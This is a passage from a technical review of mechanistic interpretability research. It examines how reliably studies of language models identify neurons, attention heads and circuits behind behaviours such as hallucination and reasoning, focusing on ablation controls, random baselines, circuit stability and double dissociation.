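The direction of the effect is also hard to interpret. If these neurons cause hallucination, suppressing them should make false answers rarer, yet accuracy fell. One possible reason is that the automatic judge marks refusals as wrong, so a model that began to say it didn't know would lose points. Counting refusals separately would show whether this explains the drop.

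Vaddi and Vaddi measured the hallucination rate itself, on 200 new questions per domain in three models. Setting the neurons to zero changed the rate by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling their activations changed it by 0.06. Neither change was statistically significant, and the random control had almost no effect. They conclude that the neurons are markers of hallucination, but that changing them is not an effective way to control it at this level of sparsity. This is compatible with the larger effects Gao and colleagues found on compliance, which is a different behaviour. There is good evidence that these neurons predict hallucination, but only weak evidence that they cause it.

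Cavus and colleagues propose a better control but leave it for later work. They would intervene on unselected neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones. If this had the same effect, it would show directly that another set would have done as well.

### Circuits that change from run to run

Circuits have the same problem, even though researchers select them by causal effect rather than correlation. Méloux and colleagues searched GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B for circuits on three tasks: indirect objects, subject–verb agreement, and completing a date range with a later year. The average overlap between circuits was 0.561 over 100 bootstrap rounds. When they paraphrased the prompts instead, the average was 0.799, but that figure excludes subject–verb agreement.

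They trace the instability to the scores. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a typical connection varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. For attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. When the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts gives a score accurate to about 10%. This separates strong connections from weak ones, but small errors can still move the many connections near the cut-off across it.

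Changing the method had a larger effect. For the date task in the instruction-tuned Llama, six combinations of scoring method and replacement value gave circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts. But the circuits had between 10 and 28 connections, and the smallest and largest had only three in common.

The evidence is weaker for the other two tasks. In the same model, the circuits for indirect objects had at most 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on about 70% of prompts, so it is not surprising that they also differed from one another. Some of the instability comes from the scoring method. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* introduces a method whose circuits overlapped at least as much as those from integrated gradients, at similar faithfulness. It also finds that different sentence templates activate different circuits, so mixing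 templates makes a selection look less stable than it would with any single template.

### Many circuits, one mechanism

The token-copying circuits that Makou and colleagues studied do work. They grouped tokens into four bands by their frequency in the training data, drew from each band, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using five conditions and three fresh datasets for each.

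In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. But two circuits from the same token-frequency band overlapped by only 0.589 on average in the 160-million-parameter model and 0.385 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less, by 0.557 and 0.366. Most of the variation between circuits was therefore unrelated to token frequency.

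These circuits were interchangeable. On a new dataset from the same band, a circuit had on average 99% to 102% of the accuracy it had on its own dataset. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to reproduce nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search samples from a family of equivalent circuits that implement one mechanism.

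Keeping only the connections that appeared in *all* five conditions worked much worse. In the largest model, this strict core had 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. The invented network at the start shows how this can happen. Its two smallest working sets are A with C and B with C. Their intersection is C alone, so a researcher who reported only the components common to every run would report a small share that cannot produce the behaviour.

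The alternative circuits overlap, however. Removing any one of the 75 reduced accuracy to 0.44% or less, whereas a circuit that shared nothing with the removed one should have kept working. The circuits probably share a common core and differ in parts that can be replaced.

The transfer test is strict enough to detect separate mechanisms, at least in tiny networks where the separation is clean. Makou and colleagues checked this by training small transformers to copy from the prompt or recall an answer from a memorised table, with the prompt's first token determining which rule applied. In six models, ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

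Their comparison between search methods is less informative. Circuits found with integrated gradients overlapped with the originals by 0.28 to 0.60, but at the same size they gave the right answer at most 24% of the time, and only 2% in the largest model. The main result is sound for copying in one family of models, and a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement supports it. The result may not carry over to single neurons, because it concerns connections between attention heads and whole MLP blocks.

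### Whether a unique answer exists

More data would make the scores more precise, but it would not single out one set if several are equally good. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in this sense, using networks small enough to check every possibility.

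One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found that 85 of these circuits computed XOR perfectly. They could interpret the neurons in each one as logic gates in 536 different ways on average. When they increased the width of the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of combinations of circuit and interpretation rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one such combination.

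For estimating a percentage, the figure of 85 overstates the number of real rivals, because adding a harmless connection to a working circuit gives another working circuit. Choosing the smallest circuit would remove many of these variants. Méloux and colleagues reply that this rule still left more than one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a quite different explanation.

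It is unclear how far the result applies to language models. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates, so a large model that uses the same neurons for many purposes might have fewer alternatives than a toy network. But a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers. Several equally good answers could explain the unstable circuits in language models, but noise in the scores could also explain them.

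Whether it matters that another set would have done as well depends on the purpose of the explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that people who need to predict or control a model can accept any explanation that lets them do so. Someone who wants to switch off a behaviour needs one set that works, and other sets are a problem only if they start producing the behaviour when that one is disabled.

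A percentage can also be meaningful when more than one set of components would do. If any five members of a committee of 20 make a quorum, 25% of the members are enough, even though no particular five are required. Similarly, the circuits that Makou and colleagues found in the largest Pythia model support the claim that about 2.8% of the connections are enough for copying. If the claim is about *which* connections do the copying, the percentage depends on how one combines the runs. Two circuits of that size with an overlap of 0.385 share about 1.6% of the model's connections and together cover 4.0%.

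Even the size of a set depends on the cut-off. Moving the pruning threshold one step up or down changed the size of these circuits by a factor of two to three, while the measure of how well their band-specific connections transferred changed by at most 5.5 points. For hallucination neurons in Gemma 3 4B, the two studies report sizes that differ by a factor of four. Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three extractions, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the components that appear in most of them. Publishing how often each component appeared would also let readers see which components recur and which are replaceable.

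## Testing whether the set is specific to the behaviour

A set of components can be repeatable and the model can fail without it, even if the set has little to do with the behaviour it is named after. To solve a word problem, a model has to read the question, write grammatical sentences, keep track of the numbers and give an answer the grader can recognise. Ablating a component needed for any of these steps lowers the score. A collapse in maths accuracy may therefore mean that the ablation damaged the model's reasoning, or only that it damaged the model's ability to write English.

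### General damage from a handful of neurons

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would disable a whole model. They added random noise to the embeddings of a 30-token passage 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. Then they set neurons to zero from the top of the ranking until the model's perplexity on the passage had risen tenfold. In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this took 3 to 45 neurons. Perplexity on other text often rose far more than tenfold.

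| Model | Neurons set to zero | Perplexity on Wikipedia text before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

The rise in perplexity of up to 20 orders of magnitude occurred in Gemma-7B, although the paper's abstract links it to a 72-billion-parameter model. In Qwen2.5-72B, perplexity rose by a factor of about 2,200, which is still enough to make the output useless.

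Three of the largest models then scored zero on all seven benchmarks, which covered maths, science, general knowledge, code and following instructions. When asked for the capital of France, Llama-3.3-70B produced a row of backslashes. Someone who tested only maths would have seen accuracy fall from 44% to 0% and might have reported finding seven reasoning neurons. Qin and colleagues rightly conclude that these neurons support basic language processing rather than a particular task.

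The score of zero on GPQA Diamond means that the model gave almost no usable answers. The benchmark has four options per question, so a model that had lost only its scientific knowledge would still get about 25% by guessing. Two of the other scores do not measure correctness. For code, Qin and colleagues counted responses from which they could extract something that looked like code. For one of the maths benchmarks, they counted responses with signs of worked reasoning, such as arithmetic symbols and words like "therefore".

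The percentages have the same weaknesses as those in earlier sections. For Llama-3-8B, the reported share of five neurons, or 2.21 per hundred million, implies about 226 million candidates. Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same layout, has 458,752 MLP neurons, and dividing by that number makes the share about 490 times as large. The share also depends on the cut-off chosen for the rise in perplexity. In Qwen2.5-32B, 45 neurons were enough for a tenfold rise, but 1,000 were not enough for a hundredfold rise. The neurons also interact strongly. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing all four critical neurons raised perplexity from 17.9 to 1.6 million, while zeroing any three raised it to 24.9 at most.

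### Random sets of the same size

The simplest control, as with the hallucination neurons, is to ablate random sets of the same size from the same layers and compare the damage. The random sets should also contain the same type of component as the original set, because *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that damage to attention and damage to feed-forward blocks produce different patterns of language errors.

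One random set is not enough, because random sets differ a lot in how much damage zeroing them does. In one of their controls, Qin and colleagues zeroed 1,000 random neurons on the input side of the MLP blocks of Llama-3.2-1B, and repeated this 100 times. Perplexity rose from 17.9 to an average of 113, with a standard deviation of 191. A standard deviation larger than the mean implies that a few sets did far more damage than the rest, and a researcher who drew only three sets could easily have missed them.

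A simple calculation shows how many sets are needed. If the chosen set is no different from a random one, the probability that it ranks as high as it does is

p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as much damage) / (1 + number of random sets)

With three random sets, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/4, however strong the result. Reaching the conventional significance threshold of 1/20 requires at least 19 random sets.

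Mishra's test of single attention heads shows why this matters. In the distilled 1.5B model, ablating the head with the highest answer-token score reduced accuracy on 500 maths problems from 60.4% to 2.6%. Ablating each of three random heads from early layers changed accuracy by less than five points, and two of the three ablations improved it. In the 7B model, however, ablating one of the three random heads reduced accuracy by 45.4 points. A large drop in accuracy is therefore not a sign that a head has a special role in reasoning, even though the 1.5B results alone seem to point to a reasoning head.

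According to Mishra, a proper version of the test would need 10 to 20 random heads from each band of layers, a check on the format of the answers, and a control for the capacity of the heads. Even 20 random heads would barely be enough, since the lowest possible p would be 1/21, just under 0.05.

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared larger sets of heads. They gave four models short logic problems, such as whether "A and B" is true when A is true and B is false. They looked for heads whose ablation weakened the model's preference for the right answer, and sorted these by attention pattern into three roles: marking the boundaries between clauses, moving information within a clause, and looking up facts. Then they ablated 8 to 64 heads from each role and compared the damage with the effect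 of ablating random heads outside the selected group.

In both Qwen3 models, ablating heads with assigned roles had a much larger effect than ablating random ones. In Qwen3-14B, ablating 64 fact-retrieval heads lowered the difference between the right answer's probability and the wrong answer's by 0.74, while ablating 64 random heads raised it by 0.04. Mistral-7B, however, degraded sharply under both kinds of ablation, and Chen and colleagues describe it as globally sensitive. Its accuracy fell from 99.4% to below 50% when it lost only eight heads with one of these roles. Without the random control, that drop would have looked like the strongest evidence for logic heads in the whole study.

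Llama-3.1-8B failed differently. With the facts placed first in the prompt, its accuracy settled at about 55% whichever role Chen and colleagues ablated and however many heads they removed. The damaged model was probably giving the same answer to almost every question, in which case its score would be close to the proportion of questions with that answer. Counting how often it answered "True" would show whether this was happening.

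The Qwen3 result is good evidence that the search found heads that matter for these prompts. But the random heads came from outside the selected group, so the control excluded heads that had already shown a large effect. This makes it somewhat easier to beat than a random draw from all heads in the same layers. The experiment also measures damage only on logic problems, so the fact-retrieval heads might be just as important for looking up a name in a list.

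### Unrelated tasks

To find out whether a set is specific to a behaviour or important in general, researchers have to test the damaged model on other tasks. Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) did this in *Math Neurosurgery* for individual weights in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They ran maths problems from GSM8K through each model and scored each weight by multiplying its size by the overall size of its input. Setting the top-scoring weights to zero destroyed the models' maths ability, but also their reading comprehension and general knowledge.

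Christ and colleagues then dropped every weight that also scored highly on a task without maths. Zeroing the remaining weights still eliminated maths ability, but it harmed other tasks only about as much as zeroing the same number of random weights. Increasing the remaining weights by 1% to 10%, depending on the model, improved GSM8K scores by 4–17%, which is harder to explain as general damage.

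Part of this result follows from the filter. If a researcher excludes from the set all the weights that matter most for reading comprehension, ablating the remaining weights in the set should do little harm to reading comprehension. A task that played no part in the selection provides better evidence. Christ and colleagues used either reading comprehension or general knowledge as the filter, and measured performance on both each time.

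Both control tasks are multiple-choice, while GSM8K requires several sentences of working. Weights that help the model write long, coherent text would matter for GSM8K but hardly at all for picking an option, so they could pass the filter and look specific to maths. A fairer control, such as working out a seating plan from a list of conditions, would require equally long answers but no arithmetic.

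Mishra used a similar idea for MLP neurons. A neuron's reasoning-specific importance is its contribution on reasoning text minus its contribution on matched text without reasoning. In the distilled 1.5B model, Mishra ablated the top neurons by this measure, then the top neurons by their contribution on reasoning text alone, and compared how much each ablation raised the NLL of the reasoning text.

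| Neurons ablated | Rise in NLL, top "reasoning-specific" neurons | Rise in NLL, top generally important neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.98 | 1.31 |
| 10% | 1.47 | 1.68 |

Random groups did far less damage. Mishra concludes that, as far as anyone can measure, reasoning-specific components are largely the generally important ones, and that protecting the specific set during pruning is the worse choice.

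The advice about pruning follows from the table, but the conclusion about specificity does not. Ablating neurons that support all text, including reasoning, should damage reasoning more than ablating neurons that support reasoning alone, so even a perfectly specific set would be expected to have a smaller effect. To settle the question, we need to know how much ablating each set damages other text, but the table gives only the damage to reasoning. If ablating the top 1% of specific neurons raised the NLL of ordinary prose by 0.02, and ablating the generally important ones raised it by 0.70, the first set would be specific to reasoning. It would not be if ablating each set raised the NLL of ordinary prose about as much as it raised the NLL of reasoning.

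Mishra's results for attention heads are stronger evidence against separate reasoning components. Mishra ranked the heads by reasoning-specific importance and by general importance. The two rankings differed about as much as two versions of the reasoning-specific ranking calculated on different data. They became more alike when Mishra used a stricter baseline, a shuffled chain of thought with the same length and types of token. Some of the apparent specificity had therefore come from differences in length and vocabulary.

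It also helps to predict which tasks the ablation will impair. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) ablated units that respond to theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe) in 20 models. The researchers predicted that performance would fall on theory-of-mind tasks and on understanding implied meanings, but not on basic language benchmarks. They also predicted a larger fall than from ablating the least active units. Without such predictions, a researcher can attribute damage to a second task to either a shared mechanism or a side effect, depending on which suits their argument.

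### Output format

A format check separates wrong answers from missing ones. If a grader counts unreadable answers as wrong, then

accuracy = share of answers that are readable × accuracy on the readable answers

Suppose an intact model always gives a readable answer and is right 60% of the time. After one ablation, half of its answers are readable, and 60% of those are right. After a second, separate ablation, all of its answers are readable, but only 30% are right. Overall accuracy is 30% in both cases, but only the second ablation lowered accuracy among readable answers. The 60% figure after the first ablation may slightly overstate the model's remaining ability, because the problems it still answers readably may be the easy ones.

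Mishra reports this check for the pruning experiments described earlier. Under the answer-token ranking, which left the two 1.5B models with almost no accuracy, only 56% to 64% of answers had the right format. Bad formatting explains some of the failures, but nearly all of the correctly formatted answers must have been wrong too. Under the reasoning-token ranking, more than 97% of answers kept the right format while accuracy halved, so formatting cannot explain that loss.

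A model can pass a format check by writing "The answer is 7" after a page of nonsense. Reading a sample of the outputs is an easy way to catch this, and measuring perplexity on ordinary prose would show whether the model can still write at all.

### Held-out data and the selection problem

The top-ranked neurons can score far above a random set even if no neuron affects the behaviour. Suppose a model has a million neurons, none of which affects reasoning, and measurement error gives each one a score drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, or the top 0.1%, will average about 3.37, while 1,000 neurons chosen at random will average about zero. The gap arises only because the first set was selected for its high scores.

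*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a well-known demonstration of this error. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many points without correcting for the number of tests. The paper gives a similar example from an untrained language model with random weights, in which some activations correlated with whether a film review was positive.

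Testing the chosen neurons on new prompts removes this kind of error, because neurons selected by chance would have an average effect close to zero there. Christ and colleagues selected weights on GSM8K's training problems and tested them on a separate set of 200. But they tried eight cut-offs, from 0.01% to 15% of the weights, and reported the one that performed best. The result can still slightly overstate the effect unless researchers also choose the cut-off on separate data.

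Held-out data cannot show whether the selected neurons form a separate group of reasoning neurons. Suppose the scores contain no error, and the neurons' true effects follow the same normal distribution. The top 0.1% will still average 3.37, and their effect will be just as large on new prompts, so the set will beat random sets every time. Yet the neurons in this network vary smoothly in how much they matter, and the researcher has only selected the most extreme ones.

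A researcher ranked a model's neurons by activation difference times gradient and reported online that a small subset had a disproportionate influence on the next token. A commenter replied that this should be unsurprising, since sorting even random neurons by gradient would turn up a few with a large effect, and asked for a specific claim about a neuron that would surprise people in the field. The researcher answered that the claim was narrower, because multiplying by the activation difference excludes neurons that are influential in general but do not respond to the change in the prompt. The selected neurons also had sharper activation peaks than average, which made them easier to interpret.

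The reply answers part of the objection, because the activation difference ties the ranking to a particular contrast, for the same reason that minimal pairs do. But ranking neurons by a product always puts some at the top, so a large effect among those neurons is still unsurprising. The sharper peaks are more interesting because the ranking does not select for them directly, though neurons whose activations change a lot between prompts may tend to have sharp peaks anyway.

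A better test is to repeat the whole search on a control task, with the same number of candidates, scoring method and cut-off. If ablating the top 0.1% of neurons for reasoning lowers reasoning accuracy by 30 points, and ablating the top 0.1% for naming capital cities lowers it by 28, the search has mostly found neurons that matter for many tasks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing results with those from a network with random weights. That is a good control for probes, but it is less useful for ablation because a random network's accuracy is already at chance.

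Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, ran a matched search of this kind. They asked people and language models about everyday situations, such as which way someone faces after turning round. For each problem, they wrote three versions that changed the relevant relation ("north of" to "south of") and three that changed an irrelevant detail (a painting to a mountain). They patched each attention head with its activation from these versions and ranked all heads twice, by sensitivity to the relation and by sensitivity to the detail. They zeroed the top heads from each ranking and measured how closely the model's answers still followed the pattern of human answers. For comparison, they also zeroed five random sets of each size, drawn from the remaining heads.

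In Gemma 4 12B, zeroing the heads sensitive to detail quickly made the model's answers less like people's, while zeroing the heads sensitive to the relation had less effect than zeroing random heads. Both sets came from the same search, so selection alone cannot explain the difference. Position might partly explain it, because the detail-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, where damage can affect everything that follows. Comparing each set with random heads from the same layers would show how much of the difference is due to position.

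### Double dissociation

Even a matched search can mislead if one task is more fragile than the other. Suppose ablating a maths set lowers the maths score by 40 points and the reading score by 5. The set may be specific to maths, or maths may be the first ability to fail in any damaged model. To tell which, a researcher also needs to ablate a reading set found in the same way.

| | Points lost in maths | Points lost in reading |
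|---|---|---|
| Ablating the maths set | 40 | 5 |
| Ablating the reading set, if maths is just fragile | 38 | 6 |
| Ablating the reading set, if both sets are specific | 4 | 30 |

Neuropsychologists call the pattern in the first and last rows a double dissociation and use it to argue that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. Differences in difficulty alone cannot produce this pattern, because performance on the more fragile task should drop more under both ablations.

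Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, looked for a double dissociation and did not find one. They borrowed a method neuroscientists use to locate brain regions. To find theory-of-mind units, they compared activations on ten false-belief stories with activations on ten stories about outdated photographs. To find maths units, they compared activations on hard and easy arithmetic. In 11 language models and five models that also process images, they zeroed the top 1% of units, the bottom 1%, and 15 random sets.

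Removing the top units did not do significantly more damage than removing random ones on any of the six benchmarks. On a set of competition maths problems, removing the bottom units did the most damage. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing the maths units did more damage than removing the theory-of-mind units. If Jamaa and colleagues had tested only whether removing theory-of-mind units reduced theory-of-mind scores, they might have reported a success for some of the models.

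This is good evidence against the method, but weaker evidence against specialised components. The researchers selected units by activation rather than by their effect on the output, and used only 20 stories for theory of mind. They also counted coordinates of each layer's output, and, as explained earlier, there is little reason to expect a concept to line up with a single unit. Removing the bottom units may have done harm because these coordinates can be negative. If "lowest activation" meant the most negative values, setting them to zero was a large change, and the least active units would also be a poor control in other experiments. Han and colleagues, who ranked MLP neurons by attribution on minimal pairs, did find dissociations in both directions across their 46 tasks.

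A double dissociation does not show what the two sets do. Maths problems contain digits and reading passages mostly do not, so neurons that merely recognise numbers could produce the whole pattern. A control task that uses the same numbers without calculation, such as copying a price from a paragraph or finding the largest number in a list, would test for this. If ablating the maths set also ruins copying, the set handles numbers, and its share of the network should be described that way.

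## Published percentages examined

Han and colleagues make the best case so far that language models have separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning. In people, understanding language, solving maths and logic problems, thinking about other minds and predicting how objects will behave each depend mainly on a different network of brain regions. This finding from neuroscience led them to ask whether language models develop a similar division during training, even though nobody designs it in.

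The researchers used 46 tasks: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and short computer programs), 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning. Each task is a collection of minimal pairs, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". In another pair, "Ali just won the competition" becomes "Ali just lost the competition", and each version is followed by a question about how Ali feels. The six models had 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers kept only the pairs where it got both versions right, and dropped any task where it did so less than 60% of the time (guessing would give 25%).

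The researchers scored every MLP neuron by attribution patching at the last token of the prompt, summed the scores over all the pairs in a task, and selected the top 0.1%. They describe this as 0.1% of the neurons with positive scores, meaning those that push the output towards the correct answer, but their counts match 0.1% of *all* MLP neurons. For each task, they selected 1,311 neurons from the smallest model, which has 40 × 32,768 = 1,310,720, and 2,523 from the largest, which has 88 × 28,672 = 2,523,136.

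### Damage within and between domains

Han and colleagues tested these sets by running each model on one task while overwriting the neurons they had selected for another, for a total of 2,070 combinations. They replaced each neuron's value with the one it has on the other version of the same problem. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Neurons selected for a task in | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
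|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

All six models showed the overall pattern individually. It was statistically significant in every domain except social reasoning (p = 0.07).

This is a double dissociation across four domains. It also includes a matched-search control, because the researchers selected every set by the same method and at the same size.

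The average fall within domains, 25.9 points, depends heavily on formal reasoning because it is taken over pairs of tasks, and the 20 formal tasks account for 380 of the 580 pairs within domains. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the average to 19.1 points.

### How many neurons two tasks share

Two tasks in the same domain had an average Jaccard overlap of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. The earlier formula, 2J / (1 + J), converts these to about 23% and 6% of each task's selected neurons. If each task has 2,000 selected neurons out of two million, that is roughly 460 and 120 shared neurons. Two random sets of that size would share about two.

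Even tasks in different domains therefore share about 60 times as many neurons as chance would produce. Some of these neurons may do something that every task needs, such as choosing between two candidate answers.

Two tasks in the same domain differ in about 77% of their neurons, so the top 0.1% is not one common set for the domain. The average overlap also doesn't determine how many neurons a domain uses in total. Formal tasks overlap by 14.2%, which means that two of them share about a quarter of their neurons. If every pair shared the same quarter, the 20 formal tasks together would use about 15 times as many neurons as one task, or 1.5% of the model. If the sharing were spread as evenly as possible, they would use about 3.5 times as many, or 0.35%. Counting only the neurons common to all 20 tasks would give at most 0.025%. Either count, of neurons used by any task or of those common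 to all, could be defended as the share for formal reasoning as a whole, but neither gives 0.1%.

### Could the prompts alone produce the pattern?

Tasks in the same domain use similar words. Physical problems mention objects and materials, and social problems mention people and feelings, so neurons that merely respond to these words could produce the same groups. Han and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways.

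The researchers first repeated the search in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. The model got both versions right for 77% of the language pairs but for only 3% to 9% of the pairs in the three reasoning domains, usually because it preferred the same answer for both. The overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap between them, compared with at least 3.5 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). The prompts therefore do not clearly separate kinds of reasoning in a model that cannot do the reasoning.

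That control is weaker than it looks, because if a model responds the same way to two prompts, attribution patching has little to measure and the ranking may be mostly noise. GPT-2 small also has only 36,864 MLP neurons, so its top 0.1% is about 37 neurons. A more direct test would be to give the large models tasks with the same vocabulary but no reasoning, such as naming the object mentioned in a sentence. If these tasks shared as many neurons with the physics problems as those problems share with one another, vocabulary would be the better explanation.

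The second test checked whether the similarity of the prompts would sort the tasks into the same four domains. On an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, grouping the tasks by neuron overlap scored 0.78. Grouping them by the meaning of whole sentences scored 0.39, by the average meaning of their words 0.36, and by the words they had in common 0.12. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than any of the similarity measures predicted. The coefficient for this extra overlap was 0.14 when controlling for sentence meaning, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other measures.

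These tests compare prompts but not answers. At the last token of the prompt the model is about to answer, and many tasks in a domain have the same type of answer, such as numbers in arithmetic or emotions in social reasoning. Minimal pairs cancel out a neuron that promotes all numbers equally, but not one that favours particular digits. Answer type is unlikely to explain everything, since some of the logic problems end in "yes" or "no" and some programs print ordinary words. The researchers could measure its contribution by comparing formal tasks with different answer types to tasks from different domains with the same answer type.

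### Changing the replacement value

Han and colleagues repeated the ablations in Qwen2.5-32B with averages and zeros. Each cell below gives the fall on other tasks in the same domain, then the fall on tasks in other domains.

| Neurons selected for | Value from the other version | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
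| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

In every cell the first number is larger, so the pattern of specialisation does not depend on the replacement value, but the size of the effect does. The fall for formal reasoning is about five times as large with values from the other version as with zeros. The researchers point out that a value from the other version misleads the model, because it is evidence for the wrong answer. A researcher who required a fall of at least ten points would find specialised neurons for three domains with the first method and for none with the other two.

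The smaller effects are still useful because they rule out a different objection. A neuron that handles grammar has almost the same activation on "86 + 15" as on "86 + 16", so swapping one value for the other barely changes it. If the researchers had only swapped activations, the tiny effect of language neurons on arithmetic might only show that the swap had left them almost unchanged. Setting the neurons to zero does change them, and scores on tasks in other domains still fell by only 0.7 points.

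None of these experiments shows that 0.1% of neurons are necessary or sufficient for a task. The researchers never tested a task with its own neurons ablated, since an effect there would be unsurprising, and they never tested the model with only the selected neurons intact. The 6.2-point fall when neurons were set to zero suggests that the model can do most formal tasks without the neurons that matter most for another formal task.

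### Changing the cut-off

The researchers also varied the number of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, using values from the other version of each problem. These averages give the four domains equal weight, which probably explains why the fall at 0.1% is 18.3 points here but 24.0 in the paper's breakdown by model.

| Neurons selected per task | Fall in the same domain | Fall in other domains | Ratio | Difference |
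|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (885) | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| 0.1% (1,769) | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 16.3 |
| 1% (17,695) | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 22.8 |
| 5% (88,474) | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 | 26.4 |

A larger set looks less specific when measured by the ratio of same-domain to other-domain damage, but more specific when measured by the difference. Han and colleagues emphasise the ratio and conclude that the most specialised neurons are at the top of the ranking. The table supports this. Enlarging the set from 0.1% to 1% adds 10.7 points of damage in the same domain and 4.2 in other domains, while enlarging it from 1% to 5% adds 14.0 and 10.4. The neurons added later are much less selective, although some of the change could come from interactions between neurons.

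There is no sign of a boundary at 0.1%. If each kind of reasoning had its own module of that size, the damage within the domain should level off once the set covered the module. Instead, it more than doubles between 0.1% and 5%. Specificity declines gradually over the same range, so a cutoff of 0.05% or 1% would be equally justified.

The overlap between tasks, measured in all six models, changes similarly. At 5%, two tasks overlap by 14.1% if they are in the same domain and by 10.2% if they are in different domains, compared with 2.6% expected by chance. The difference is still statistically significant but much smaller than at 0.1%.

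One of the paper's most striking demonstrations uses the largest cut-off. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B how several days in a hot car would affect a rubber band. When they set the top 5% of language neurons to zero, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. It wrote good sentences with wrong conclusions when they did the same to the top 5% of physical-reasoning neurons. They chose 5%, which is 50 times as many neurons as in the main analysis, to make the effects visible in a single answer.

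The evidence for specialisation is strong. It appears in all six models, at all four cut-offs and, in the model where the researchers checked, with all three replacement values. The researchers chose the 0.1% as a setting, and their results would support almost any other small percentage in its place.

### Why Mishra found the opposite

Mishra, who could not separate reasoning-specific components from generally important ones, made different choices at almost every step.

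| | Han and colleagues | Mishra |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 46 tasks with short answers | Word problems with a chain of thought |
| Model size for the neuron tests | 24 to 123 billion parameters | 1.5 billion |
| Tokens scored | Last token of the prompt | All reasoning tokens |
| Contrast | Two versions of a problem | Reasoning and other text |
| Ablation | Values from the other version, means or zeros | Means for attention heads, groups of neurons |
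| Damage measured on | The same domain and other domains | Reasoning text |

Both findings could be true. Comparing minimal pairs excludes most of the neurons that keep sentences grammatical, whereas averaging over a whole chain of thought includes them. Specialisation could also depend on model size, although Han and colleagues' results show no steady trend above 24 billion parameters. The ratio of damage within domains to damage between them was about 6 in both the 24- and 70-billion-parameter models, and 11 to 12 in the two 32-billion-parameter models.

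An experiment to decide between these explanations could use the Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, because both studies included some of them. At each size, a researcher would use both methods to select equal numbers of neurons. The model would then do two writing tasks of equal length. In one it would solve word problems, and in the other it would mention the same numbers without needing to calculate, such as by retelling a shopping trip. The researcher would ablate each set of neurons during both tasks and compare the damage with that from ablating random sets in the same layers. Free text has no paired prompt to supply replacement activations, so the researcher would have to use mean activations or zeros, and the sets would probably need to be larger than 0.1% of neurons.

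If disabling the neurons selected with minimal pairs harmed performance on the word problems much more than on the retelling, but only in large models, model size would explain the disagreement. If this happened at every size, but never with the neurons selected from whole chains of thought, the selection method would explain it. If neither set had this specific effect at any size, the specialisation that Han and colleagues found might be limited to the moment when a model chooses a short answer.

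### Other figures for reasoning and safety

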